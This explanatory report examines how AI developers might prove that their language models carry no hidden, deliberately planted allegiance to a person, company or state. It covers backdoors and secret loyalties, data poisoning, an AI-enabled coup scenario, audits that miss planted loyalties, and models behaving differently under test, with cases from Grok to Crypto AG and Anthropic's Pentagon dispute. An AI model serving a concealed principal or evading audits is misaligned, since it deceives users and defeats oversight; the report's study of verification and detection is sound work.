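# How an AI developer could show outsiders that its models have no hidden allegiance

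## What a hidden allegiance is, and who wants proof that there is none

A hidden allegiance is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Research papers call it a "secret loyalty" and call the actor the principal, which may be a person, a company or a state. The models are large language models, which run chatbots such as Claude and Grok and also write software, summarise intelligence and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anyone who depends on such a model has reason to ask whether it also serves someone else's interests. The developer can deny it, but developers of the leading commercial models rarely let outsiders take away the model or its training data, which are valuable and easy to copy. Persuading a customer, a regulator or a rival state would therefore usually require other evidence.

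This report follows the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026). A hidden allegiance is a disposition that someone installed on purpose, that favours an identifiable principal, and that has not been disclosed to the people who operate, audit or use the model. These conditions call for different sorts of evidence. For instance, tests may reveal that a model favours a certain company, but showing that an engineer intended this requires evidence about the engineer.

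### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. Training, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text and code, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then adjusts them further, using a smaller set of chosen examples and graded answers, to turn the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Once the model is in use, the developer, or a business that builds on the model, usually puts a system prompt before every conversation. This is a set of standing instructions that its writer can change in minutes without changing the weights.

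The weights also change, because developers keep training and updating frontier models, the most capable of their time, after release, as Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Someone could introduce an allegiance during any of these changes, so a clean result for the March version does not show that the April version is clean.

Ordinary software can also hide a malicious function, but that function is made of written instructions, which a competent reader can in principle find and follow. Models are harder to check, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from tampering, because they learn their behaviour from patterns in data. An attacker who poisons the data by adding doctored examples can bias the outputs and leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Someone with all of the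 model's weights would have billions of numbers, none of which is a readable instruction such as "favour this company".

### When it activates and what it does

Hidden allegiances differ a great deal among themselves. Kwon and colleagues place them on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has fixed, such as a certain phrase, to a continuous assessment of the situation by the model. Action breadth runs from one action specified in advance to whatever the model judges useful in the circumstances. The corners look like this:

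| | Fixed action | Action of the model's choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A coding model inserts one particular security flaw when a certain phrase appears in a file. | A model behaves normally until someone enters a password, then puts all its abilities at that person's service. |
| **Any suitable situation** | A purchasing assistant puts the principal's product first in every comparison. | A model examines each task for chances to help the principal, and picks both the moment and the means. |

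The top left corner is a standard backdoor, where the attacker decides during training what the model will do and when. Joe Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with full loyalty, the bottom right corner, where the attacker supplies only a goal. The model then has to work out who the principal is, what would help, and whether acting now would risk discovery. Real cases can lie between these corners. For an auditing experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise.

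Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for the bottom right corner, but that later models might soon have them. By May 2026 Banerjee judged that attackers could already train, or nearly train, a model to be loyal in the way they intend. He was much less certain how well such a model could conceal its loyalty.

Hidden triggers and hidden loyalties pose different problems for a verifier. Checking a suspected trigger is easy, since the verifier can enter it and look at the output. Checking for loyalty to a given principal takes many tests in varied situations, and some way to tell systematic favouritism from noise. But Kwon observes that the list of plausible principals is finite, while a trigger phrase could be almost anything. Banerjee estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies,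 and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training infrastructure. These numbers are guesses, but such a list lets a verifier test for loyalty to named parties instead of running an open-ended search. The list helps less if the allegiance stays dormant until someone enters a password.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

The best-known case probably falls just outside the definition. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's stance on an issue before offering an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at his first attempt. In *Grok* (2025), he recounts asking for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible record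 of its reasoning showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one such record, in which "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Kwon and colleagues write that the model consulted Musk's views "systematically" on some questions, which seems a little strong given these mixed results.

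Willison checked the system prompt for an instruction, the obvious cause, and found none. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added a line to the system prompt telling the model to answer from independent analysis. If that explanation is right, Grok 4 had a principal that users had not been warned about, but this was not a hidden allegiance because nobody had installed the behaviour on purpose. Two details support the explanation. The searches appeared on the user's screen, which would be unlikely if xAI were trying to hide the behaviour, and asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, could produce a very different answer. However, neither detail shows what happened in training, and outsiders have only xAI's word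 for that.

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests how a model could acquire a secret loyalty by accident. If answers that please the chief executive happen to score well in training, the model may learn to please the chief executive. If such accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones would be easier to pass off as accidents, especially when the model favours a famous person who appears throughout the training data. An auditor who finds favouritism therefore has good reason to investigate further, but does not yet have proof that anyone intended it.

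Political bias that a model absorbs from its data fails the definition for the same reason, and often for a second one, since a general lean to the left or right serves no particular actor. Deliberate bias is harder to classify. Banerjee and Aarne count a model poisoned to favour the Chinese Communist Party as a form of subversion, though the least worrying one, because ordinary evaluations find it fairly easily. If the party or its agents did the poisoning, this is a hidden allegiance, because it has an author and a beneficiary and users don't know about it. If an extremist poisons a model with an ideology but has no person or organisation in mind, it is not. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* uses a narrower definition, which covers only models that aim at the principal's interests as such, whatever these turn out to be. That distinction is useful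 to people who study how models reason, but it matters less to a customer whose briefings lean towards a foreign government, so the broader definition is better for proving that a model has no hidden allegiance.

A developer may announce a restriction or a loyalty openly. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a long "constitution" on how the model should behave and uses it in training. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that the document sets up a hierarchy of "principals" with Anthropic in ultimate authority. This allegiance is open, so a customer who dislikes it can go elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties of this kind. But disclosure may not cover everything a developer's models do. Anthropic states that the constitution is for its mainline, general-access models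 and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, and concedes in *Claude's new constitution* that outputs may not always live up to the text. If a developer published one restriction and quietly trained in another, for its own benefit or a partner's, the second would be a hidden allegiance.

A loyalty that a government secretly orders is still a hidden allegiance, even if the order is lawful and the developer had no choice, because the model serves a principal its users don't know about. In such a case, outsiders also can't rely on the company's public denial, the simplest form of evidence, because the same order may forbid the company to tell the truth.

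The last case is a misaligned model, which training has left with goals that nobody intended. Such a model may deceive its overseers as thoroughly as a planted agent would, for example to preserve itself, but it doesn't count as having a hidden allegiance because nobody planted its goals and it serves no outside principal. The methods for finding it also differ in part. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a deliberate attacker has to touch the training process somewhere, and so may leave traces in logs, data or code. An attacker may also be deterred by fear of punishment. But an attacker who knows which audits are coming can keep adjusting the model until it passes them, whereas accidental misalignment involves no such attacker.

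### Who might install one

Outsiders could plant a hidden allegiance by poisoning public data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on it, which let users get past the model's safety rules. This backdoor served no principal, but one person working alone had planted it in a prominent model. An insider, such as an engineer with access to the training data, could tamper with a model more directly. A foreign intelligence service could use either route, and Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI systems can do AI research unaided. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists misaligned AI systems, and combinations of all these, as possible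 culprits.

The culprit could also be one of the company's own leaders, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely one. The paper is about how a very small group could seize a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways: institutions might replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems might be secretly loyal, or a few people might keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. In the secret-loyalty scenario, a chief executive directs AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors, until their descendants run military equipment. Banerjee gives more mundane reasons to worry about executives. They have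 access to the training infrastructure, can get around monitoring, and will be among the last to lose their jobs to automation.

There are reasons to doubt that executives could or would plant a secret loyalty. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors themselves thought it would be very difficult to slip one into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take so much technical labour. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the labour. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a plotter has to install exactly the intended goal, which is a version of the unsolved problem of aligning AI, and might end up handing power to a model with some other goal. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't stop everyone, since some people would accept a large chance of disaster for a small chance of a loyal superintelligence. Banerjee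 adds that the loyalties researchers have planted so far mostly behaved as intended. These points don't establish how likely executives are to plant a loyalty, but they are enough to keep treating executives as suspects.

Proof is harder when the developer's own executives are among the suspects. If a foreign service has poisoned the data, the developer is a victim and wants to find the fault, so outsiders can treat its logs and internal audits as fallible but made in good faith. If the chief executive may be the culprit, the suspect controls the organisation that supplies the logs and test results and chooses which copy of the model the auditors see. Forethought therefore wants security measures strong enough to constrain senior executives too. It also warns that outside auditors might miss a loyalty because they have weaker AI tools than the company, or too little access to the model's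 internals and training data. Outsiders cannot tell whether a chief executive's denial is true, and even a sincere denial may be wrong if an insider has planted a loyalty without the executive's knowledge.

### The customer, the regulator and the rival state

Customers have the narrowest question, which is whether the model they receive favours somebody else at their expense. Many of them are government bodies. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A customer can send the model as many inputs as it pays for, but the developer withholds the weights, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying, and the training data and methods, because a competitor could use them.

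A regulator seeks proof on behalf of people who never chose the model, and its questions cover every setting in which the model runs. It may have legal power to demand documents, so the developer's concern is mainly to limit what it hands over. Storing weights on the regulator's server gives thieves another target, a trade secret in its files may reach a competitor, and records that show the absence of an allegiance may also reveal an unrelated breach of the law. A government can itself be the principal, so a regulator's certificate will satisfy only those who trust the government behind it.

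The rival state trusts neither the company nor the government behind it. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined case from 2028, in which Chinese operatives corrupt an American coding model so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software, and nobody notices for nine months. A Chinese ministry could imagine the same attack through an American model that its own programmers use, with the developer as an accomplice. The developer wants to keep nearly everything secret from such an audience, including the weights, the data, the algorithms, the model's full capabilities and its protections against theft. Its own government would probably insist on this even if the company were willing to share, because an inspection thorough enough to find a hidden allegiance might also teach the inspector how to copy or attack the model.

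## What makes such a claim credible to someone who distrusts the developer

Evidence that a model has no hidden allegiance should persuade a distrustful outsider only if a developer with a disloyal model could not have produced the same evidence as easily. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it, so regulators learned little from a pass about how much the cars polluted on the road. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" in AI, which is how to make safety evaluations deception-proof.

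Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence is worth:

odds of disloyalty afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this evidence if the model is disloyal ÷ chance of it if the model is clean)

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is disloyal, and that every loyal model passes a certain test. If nine in ten disloyal models also pass, a pass lowers the customer's estimate to about 4.5%. If one in ten passes, the estimate falls to about 0.5%. A developer's denial leaves the estimate at 5%, because honest and dishonest developers would both issue one.

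### Assurances, signals and disclosures

Economists call a bare assurance "cheap talk" because the speaker loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get wider as their interests diverge.

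Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple version, which fits a developer reporting how thoroughly it has checked its training data. The true thoroughness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to guess it correctly, and the developer wants the guess to be too high by an amount b. The developer can then credibly report only which of several ranges the number falls in, and each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If b is 0.1, the ranges are 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, so the developer can credibly say only "poor" or "good". These messages lead to guesses of 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is possible, and the customer learns nothing from any message.

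A denial of hidden allegiance is even less credible. A model either has a hidden allegiance or doesn't, and the developer wants the customer to believe it doesn't, whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that no message is ever informative in such a game.

Penalties for lying can help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to statements that cannot be false. A denial made under oath to a regulator falls between the two. It is more credible than a blog post, but only if the person swearing knows the truth and has some reason to fear being caught in a lie.

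A costly signal is an action that costs an honest developer less than a dishonest one. Warranties are the usual example, since a maker of bad products expects to pay out more often. A developer could promise its customers $1 billion if anyone ever found a hidden allegiance in its model. But if the chance of discovery were 2%, a developer that knew its model was disloyal would expect to pay only $20 million, which an intelligence service might willingly cover. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how well hidden allegiances can be detected. The promise also shows only that the developer believes its model is loyal, and the developer may be wrong.

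When outsiders can check a disclosure, the developer can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, independently in the same year, argued that such disclosure tends to become complete without any law requiring it. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains the argument, known as unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then infers that the silent firms have worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and this continues until only the firm with the worst news has no reason to disclose.

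### Why silence proves little

A customer can't treat a developer as guilty just because it keeps its records closed. That inference depends on unravelling. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), unravelling requires that disclosure cost the firm nothing and that the audience know the firm has the information. Neither condition holds for AI developers. Training records contain methods that competitors want, and a developer may never have searched its model for a hidden allegiance, in which case it has no result to publish. These innocent reasons for silence make it harder to tell which developers are hiding something.

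Suppose that 95 of 100 developers have models with no hidden allegiance and the other 5 have disloyal models. If disclosure had no drawbacks and all 95 opened their records, any developer that stayed silent would have a disloyal model. If 60 of the 95 kept quiet to protect trade secrets, the silent group would contain those 60 and the 5 with disloyal models. An outsider who saw a developer stay silent would then raise their estimate of the chance that its model is disloyal from 5% to only about 8%.

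*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews other reasons sellers stay silent. Some avoid collecting information so that nobody can demand it. Others hold back good news because a later silence would then be harder to explain. A developer that published a clean audit of its March model would face awkward questions if it published none for its April model.

Their own experiment suggests that audiences also make the opposite mistake of judging silence too favorably. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player a number from 1 to 5, which the player could truthfully reveal or keep secret. A second player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, only a player with a 1 would stay silent, but players stayed silent more often than that, and many of their partners guessed far above the true average of the hidden numbers.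 Guesses improved when the researchers told the guessers how often players with each number had stayed silent.

To a customer or regulator, a developer's refusal to grant access is weak evidence that it has something to hide, and how weak depends on the reason it gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Methods that let a developer prove a claim without exposing its secrets would make refusals stronger evidence, because they would remove the best innocent reason for refusing, which is the need to protect those secrets.

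### Four claims inside one

"Our model has no hidden allegiance" combines at least four claims, which need different evidence:

- An examination of the model found no hidden allegiance.
- The developer trained the model in the way it declared.
- The model in service is the one that the auditors examined.
- Later versions keep the property.

An auditor can truthfully report finding nothing in a disloyal model. In Lamerton and Roger's auditing experiment, models altered to serve a politician acted on that loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met the activation condition. Five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly, never exposed the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician the model served, even if they knew the activation condition. When they did know the politician, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts.

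Evidence about training consists of records of the data, the settings and the changes people made. A developer could disclose all of these accurately and still have a disloyal model if someone had poisoned the data before the developer collected it. Reading the data may not reveal the problem, because in experiments that Forethought cites, traits passed from one model to another through innocuous-looking training data, even after filtering.

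The developer needs some way to show that the model in service matches the one that was examined. But a customer's answers also depend on the system prompt, the connected tools and the rules that route each request to a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing those rules for some users, or at certain times of day, can materially alter a system's behaviour. A developer could also serve the examined weights to everyone but secretly instruct one ministry's copy to favour a certain supplier.

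The claim that later versions also have no hidden allegiance requires evidence about every update. Suppose a developer proves that since the audit it has trained its model only on new arithmetic problems, which added no allegiance. If the audited version already had an allegiance that the auditors missed, the new version probably has it too, because hidden behaviours can survive further training. Brundage and colleagues think even an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

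All four claims can therefore be true even if the model is disloyal. Matching copies and tracking updates extend an audit's result to other copies and later dates, but they cannot make a weak audit stronger.

### Three demands on any method

A verification method must let a developer show that a true claim is true, detect a false claim with a known probability, and protect both sides' secrets.

An honest developer can fail a badly designed test. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent, and told it who the politician was and what condition activated the loyalty. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits before they gave it the loyalty and in 40% afterwards, so a regulator relying on that test alone would have suspected the wrong model.

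The probability of catching a false claim usually has to come from a planted-loyalty test, in which auditors search a set of models, some of which researchers have deliberately given hidden loyalties. Without a detection rate, nobody can do the calculation at the start of this section or determine how much weight to give a report that auditors found nothing. The rate applies only to the kinds of loyalty that the researchers planted, and an attacker may choose another kind.

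The verifier also has reason to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a prover (here, the developer) who knows the detailed tests in advance can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes them but defeats their purpose.

Harack's preferred solution is to run agreed code on the private data and show the verifier only the result and evidence that the right code ran on the right data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated this. Harack thinks others could use it at scale today, although Brundage and colleagues note that the partners had tested it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Harack also doubts that current hardware would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything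 else, protects secrets with mathematics rather than hardware.

### Why nobody can prove the negative outright

The full claim covers everything the model might ever do. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 pieces, so auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Auditors can still put an upper limit on how often a model shows favouritism. If it does so in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n random conversations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Auditors who check 10,000 random conversations and find no favouritism can therefore be 95% confident that it occurs in less than 0.03% of all conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 cases daily. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise favouritism and that the model behaves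 the same way when it detects a test. It helps very little against a loyalty triggered by a password, because a random sample will almost certainly not include the password and the attacker may need to use it only once.

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, since the weights define exactly how the model turns inputs into outputs. But the proof would need a definition of favouritism precise enough to exclude cases where a purchasing assistant recommends the principal's product because it is the best one. Current techniques for proving that a neural network has some property on every input handle much simpler properties, mostly in much smaller networks.

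For today's models, a developer can prove some facts about files and computations, such as that a particular program produced a particular output. It can also make narrow claims about behaviour very probable, such as that the model does not favour any of 25 named officials and executives in a specified set of tasks. Concluding from this evidence that the model has no hidden allegiance to anyone still requires judgement.

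### Whom the verifier has to trust

Every kind of evidence requires the verifier to trust someone or something:

| Evidence | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's denial | The developer's honesty and its knowledge of its own model |
| Tests from outside | The auditor's skill and honesty, and the developer to give auditors and customers the same model |
| Examination of the internals | The auditor and its tools, and the developer to supply the right weights |
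| Published red-team results | The developer to publish the bad results as well |
| Training records | Whoever kept the records, and the completeness of what they kept |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the software that carries it out, and the link between the proved statement and the real model |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to whoever has physical control of it |
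| Arms control inspection | Whoever built and guarded the inspection equipment |

Assessing the evidence means naming the party that has to be trusted, because the same evidence can be strong for one audience and worthless for another. An American hospital may be content to trust an American chip maker, but a Chinese ministry that suspects the US government of directing the developer has to consider that the government might direct the chip maker too. Assessing the evidence also means asking what it would establish if the trusted party were honest. A mathematical proof is the easiest evidence to trust, for instance, but it may prove only that a certain file produced a certain answer.

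Brundage and colleagues do this for general safety and security audits, which they divide into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors test a system for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they may miss deliberate concealment. At the second, they also spend months studying internal documents and interviewing staff, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, auditors have access to everything for years, and the remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At the highest level, called "treaty-grade", the main remaining dangers are unforeseen evasion techniques and undiscovered flaws in the cryptography. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

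An audit at the second level could therefore be useful when the developer is a victim of sabotage. But if the chief executive ordered the hidden allegiance, only the two levels that were not yet feasible are meant to deal with the deception.

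## Suppliers who have tried to prove they had no backdoor

Suppliers of telephone equipment, antivirus software, cipher machines and computer chips have faced suspicion that their products secretly served a government. A backdoor in such products is usually a hidden way to get in or take control. The suppliers all denied having one, but the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG was lying. Huawei and Kaspersky opened their source code to inspectors.

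### Huawei's source code

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, a major supplier to British telephone networks, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. Engineers there read the source code of Huawei's products and attacked the equipment to find flaws. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei's own employees were doing the checking. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British intelligence official supervised the centre and reported every year.

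The board's early reports were reassuring, but in July 2018 it wrote that it could give only "limited assurance" that the centre had dealt with the risks to national security. One reason was that the engineers could not show that the code they read was the code in the network. Telephone equipment runs a machine-readable program, which a computer produces from the source code. An inspector can check that the two match by producing the program again and comparing it, bit by bit, with what the company shipped. Innocent differences, such as a time stamp or another version of a software tool, spoil the comparison, so the company first has to make its production process exactly repeatable, which Huawei had not done. In its 2019 report the board described a process that tracked its components so poorly that nobody could vouch for the delivered product from end to end. In one product the engineers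 counted 70 complete copies of four versions of the same encryption library.

The engineers found many flaws, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. That judgment offers limited reassurance, because an attacker has little need to plant a flaw in software that already has so many accidental ones, and a planted flaw could pass for another mistake.

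The evidence persuaded British ministers for a while. In January 2020 they let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G networks. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign products that Britain had spent ten years inspecting, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer count on managing the risk. In July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

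AI auditors face the same matching problem, though there are technical ways to compare the weights they examine with those in service.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Antivirus software can read every file on a computer, may copy suspicious ones to its maker's servers, and receives new detection rules many times a day. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow, because Russian law might compel it to help Russian intelligence.

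Kaspersky responded by offering more than Huawei did. It moved the processing of European customers' data to Switzerland, hired outside auditors, and in 2018 opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich, the first of several. Governments and business customers could read the source code, past updates and detection rules there. They could also rebuild the software and compare it with the version on sale, the check that Huawei's inspectors had struggled to make.

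No reviewer has publicly reported finding a backdoor in Kaspersky's software. But in June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned its sale to anyone in the United States, and from 29 September it also barred the company from sending updates to existing American users. The Department based its case on what the Russian government could make the company do, and an update would be the obvious way to do it. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns, and that it had offered to let an independent party verify its products.

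Kaspersky had given outsiders better evidence about its existing code than almost any competitor, but inspecting that code could not reveal what a Russian ministry might later order the company to do. An independent reviewer could check every update before release, although this would delay detection rules meant to stop new viruses quickly. AI developers release new versions less often, so a review before each release would be less of a burden for them.

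### Crypto AG, where the suspicion was right

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and its Swiss neutrality was part of the appeal. The CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970. Under their ownership, it sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to most of the others, whose messages the two agencies could read. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, using an internal CIA history.

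According to that history, the designers meant the weakened ciphers to pass the usual statistical tests and to look like an error if anyone noticed the flaw. Some of Crypto AG's engineers noticed weaknesses, but managers kept them from making repairs. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler knew nothing of the scheme, so his sincere denials were no evidence that the machines were secure. Several governments stopped buying after he went public with his doubts. According to the CIA's account, Iran resumed buying almost at once.

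The Swiss government did not help Crypto AG's customers either. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company. Ownership was the decisive fact about Crypto AG, and a customer could have taken a machine apart without learning it. An AI auditor who examines only the model could likewise miss who owns its developer.

### Nvidia's denial

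In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. In a blog post in August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers.

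Nvidia gave China a reason to believe its denial but no new way to check it. The regulator published no technical evidence for the accusation. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September reportedly told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. They also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to know whether any evidence would have satisfied them. The denial also could not cover future chips, because Congress might still require tracking in them.

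### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most complete AI case began with a contract dispute over restrictions Anthropic had openly declared and the company's control over new versions of Claude. Nobody claimed to have found a hidden allegiance in the model.

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had been using government versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

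Until then the Department had treated Anthropic as trustworthy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that one of the Department's agencies gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines.

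Michael had some grounds for unease. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited Anthropic's ability to change guardrails and weights, and an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael also told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to a red line. But before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

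Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and two of its executives filed declarations explaining why. They said the company hands a finished model to the Department or to a contractor. After that, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The software includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

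The Department was well placed to contradict these statements, since it and its contractors ran the model, but it offered no evidence against them. On 17 March Michael had called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Anthropic's evidence settled the accusation about real-time access, partly because the Department controlled the system and could have checked.

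### The argument moves to updates

The Department now argued that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. If Anthropic did that without telling the Department, the model would meet the definition of having a hidden allegiance, with the developer as the principal. But the argument concerned only future models. The Department had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and it never claimed that the audit had found any.

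Anthropic answered that the customer decides which versions to use. The company cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement model instead. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had introduced nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that these tests would be enough to find vulnerabilities.

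Lin's observation establishes only who produced evidence in a lawsuit. Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques often missed a planted loyalty, so a developer that wanted to hide an alteration from the Department's tests might well succeed. Lin also recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if the tests were too weak for Anthropic, they were also too weak for its competitors.

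### Two statutes and two rulings

On 27 August Lin set aside the designation that Hegseth had made under the first law. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. The laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
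| **Who may pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party may do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | The majority relied on a broader verb, "manipulate" |
| **Does motive matter?** | Yes: the judge required some basis to suspect covert sabotage | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| **Result** | The judge set the designation aside | The designation stands |

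Lin read the statute before her as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at positions taken openly in a contract negotiation. She also doubted that the Department believed its accusation. In February Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and on 4 March Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. It had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand, when Anthropic could have cleared up the Department's misunderstanding of the technology.

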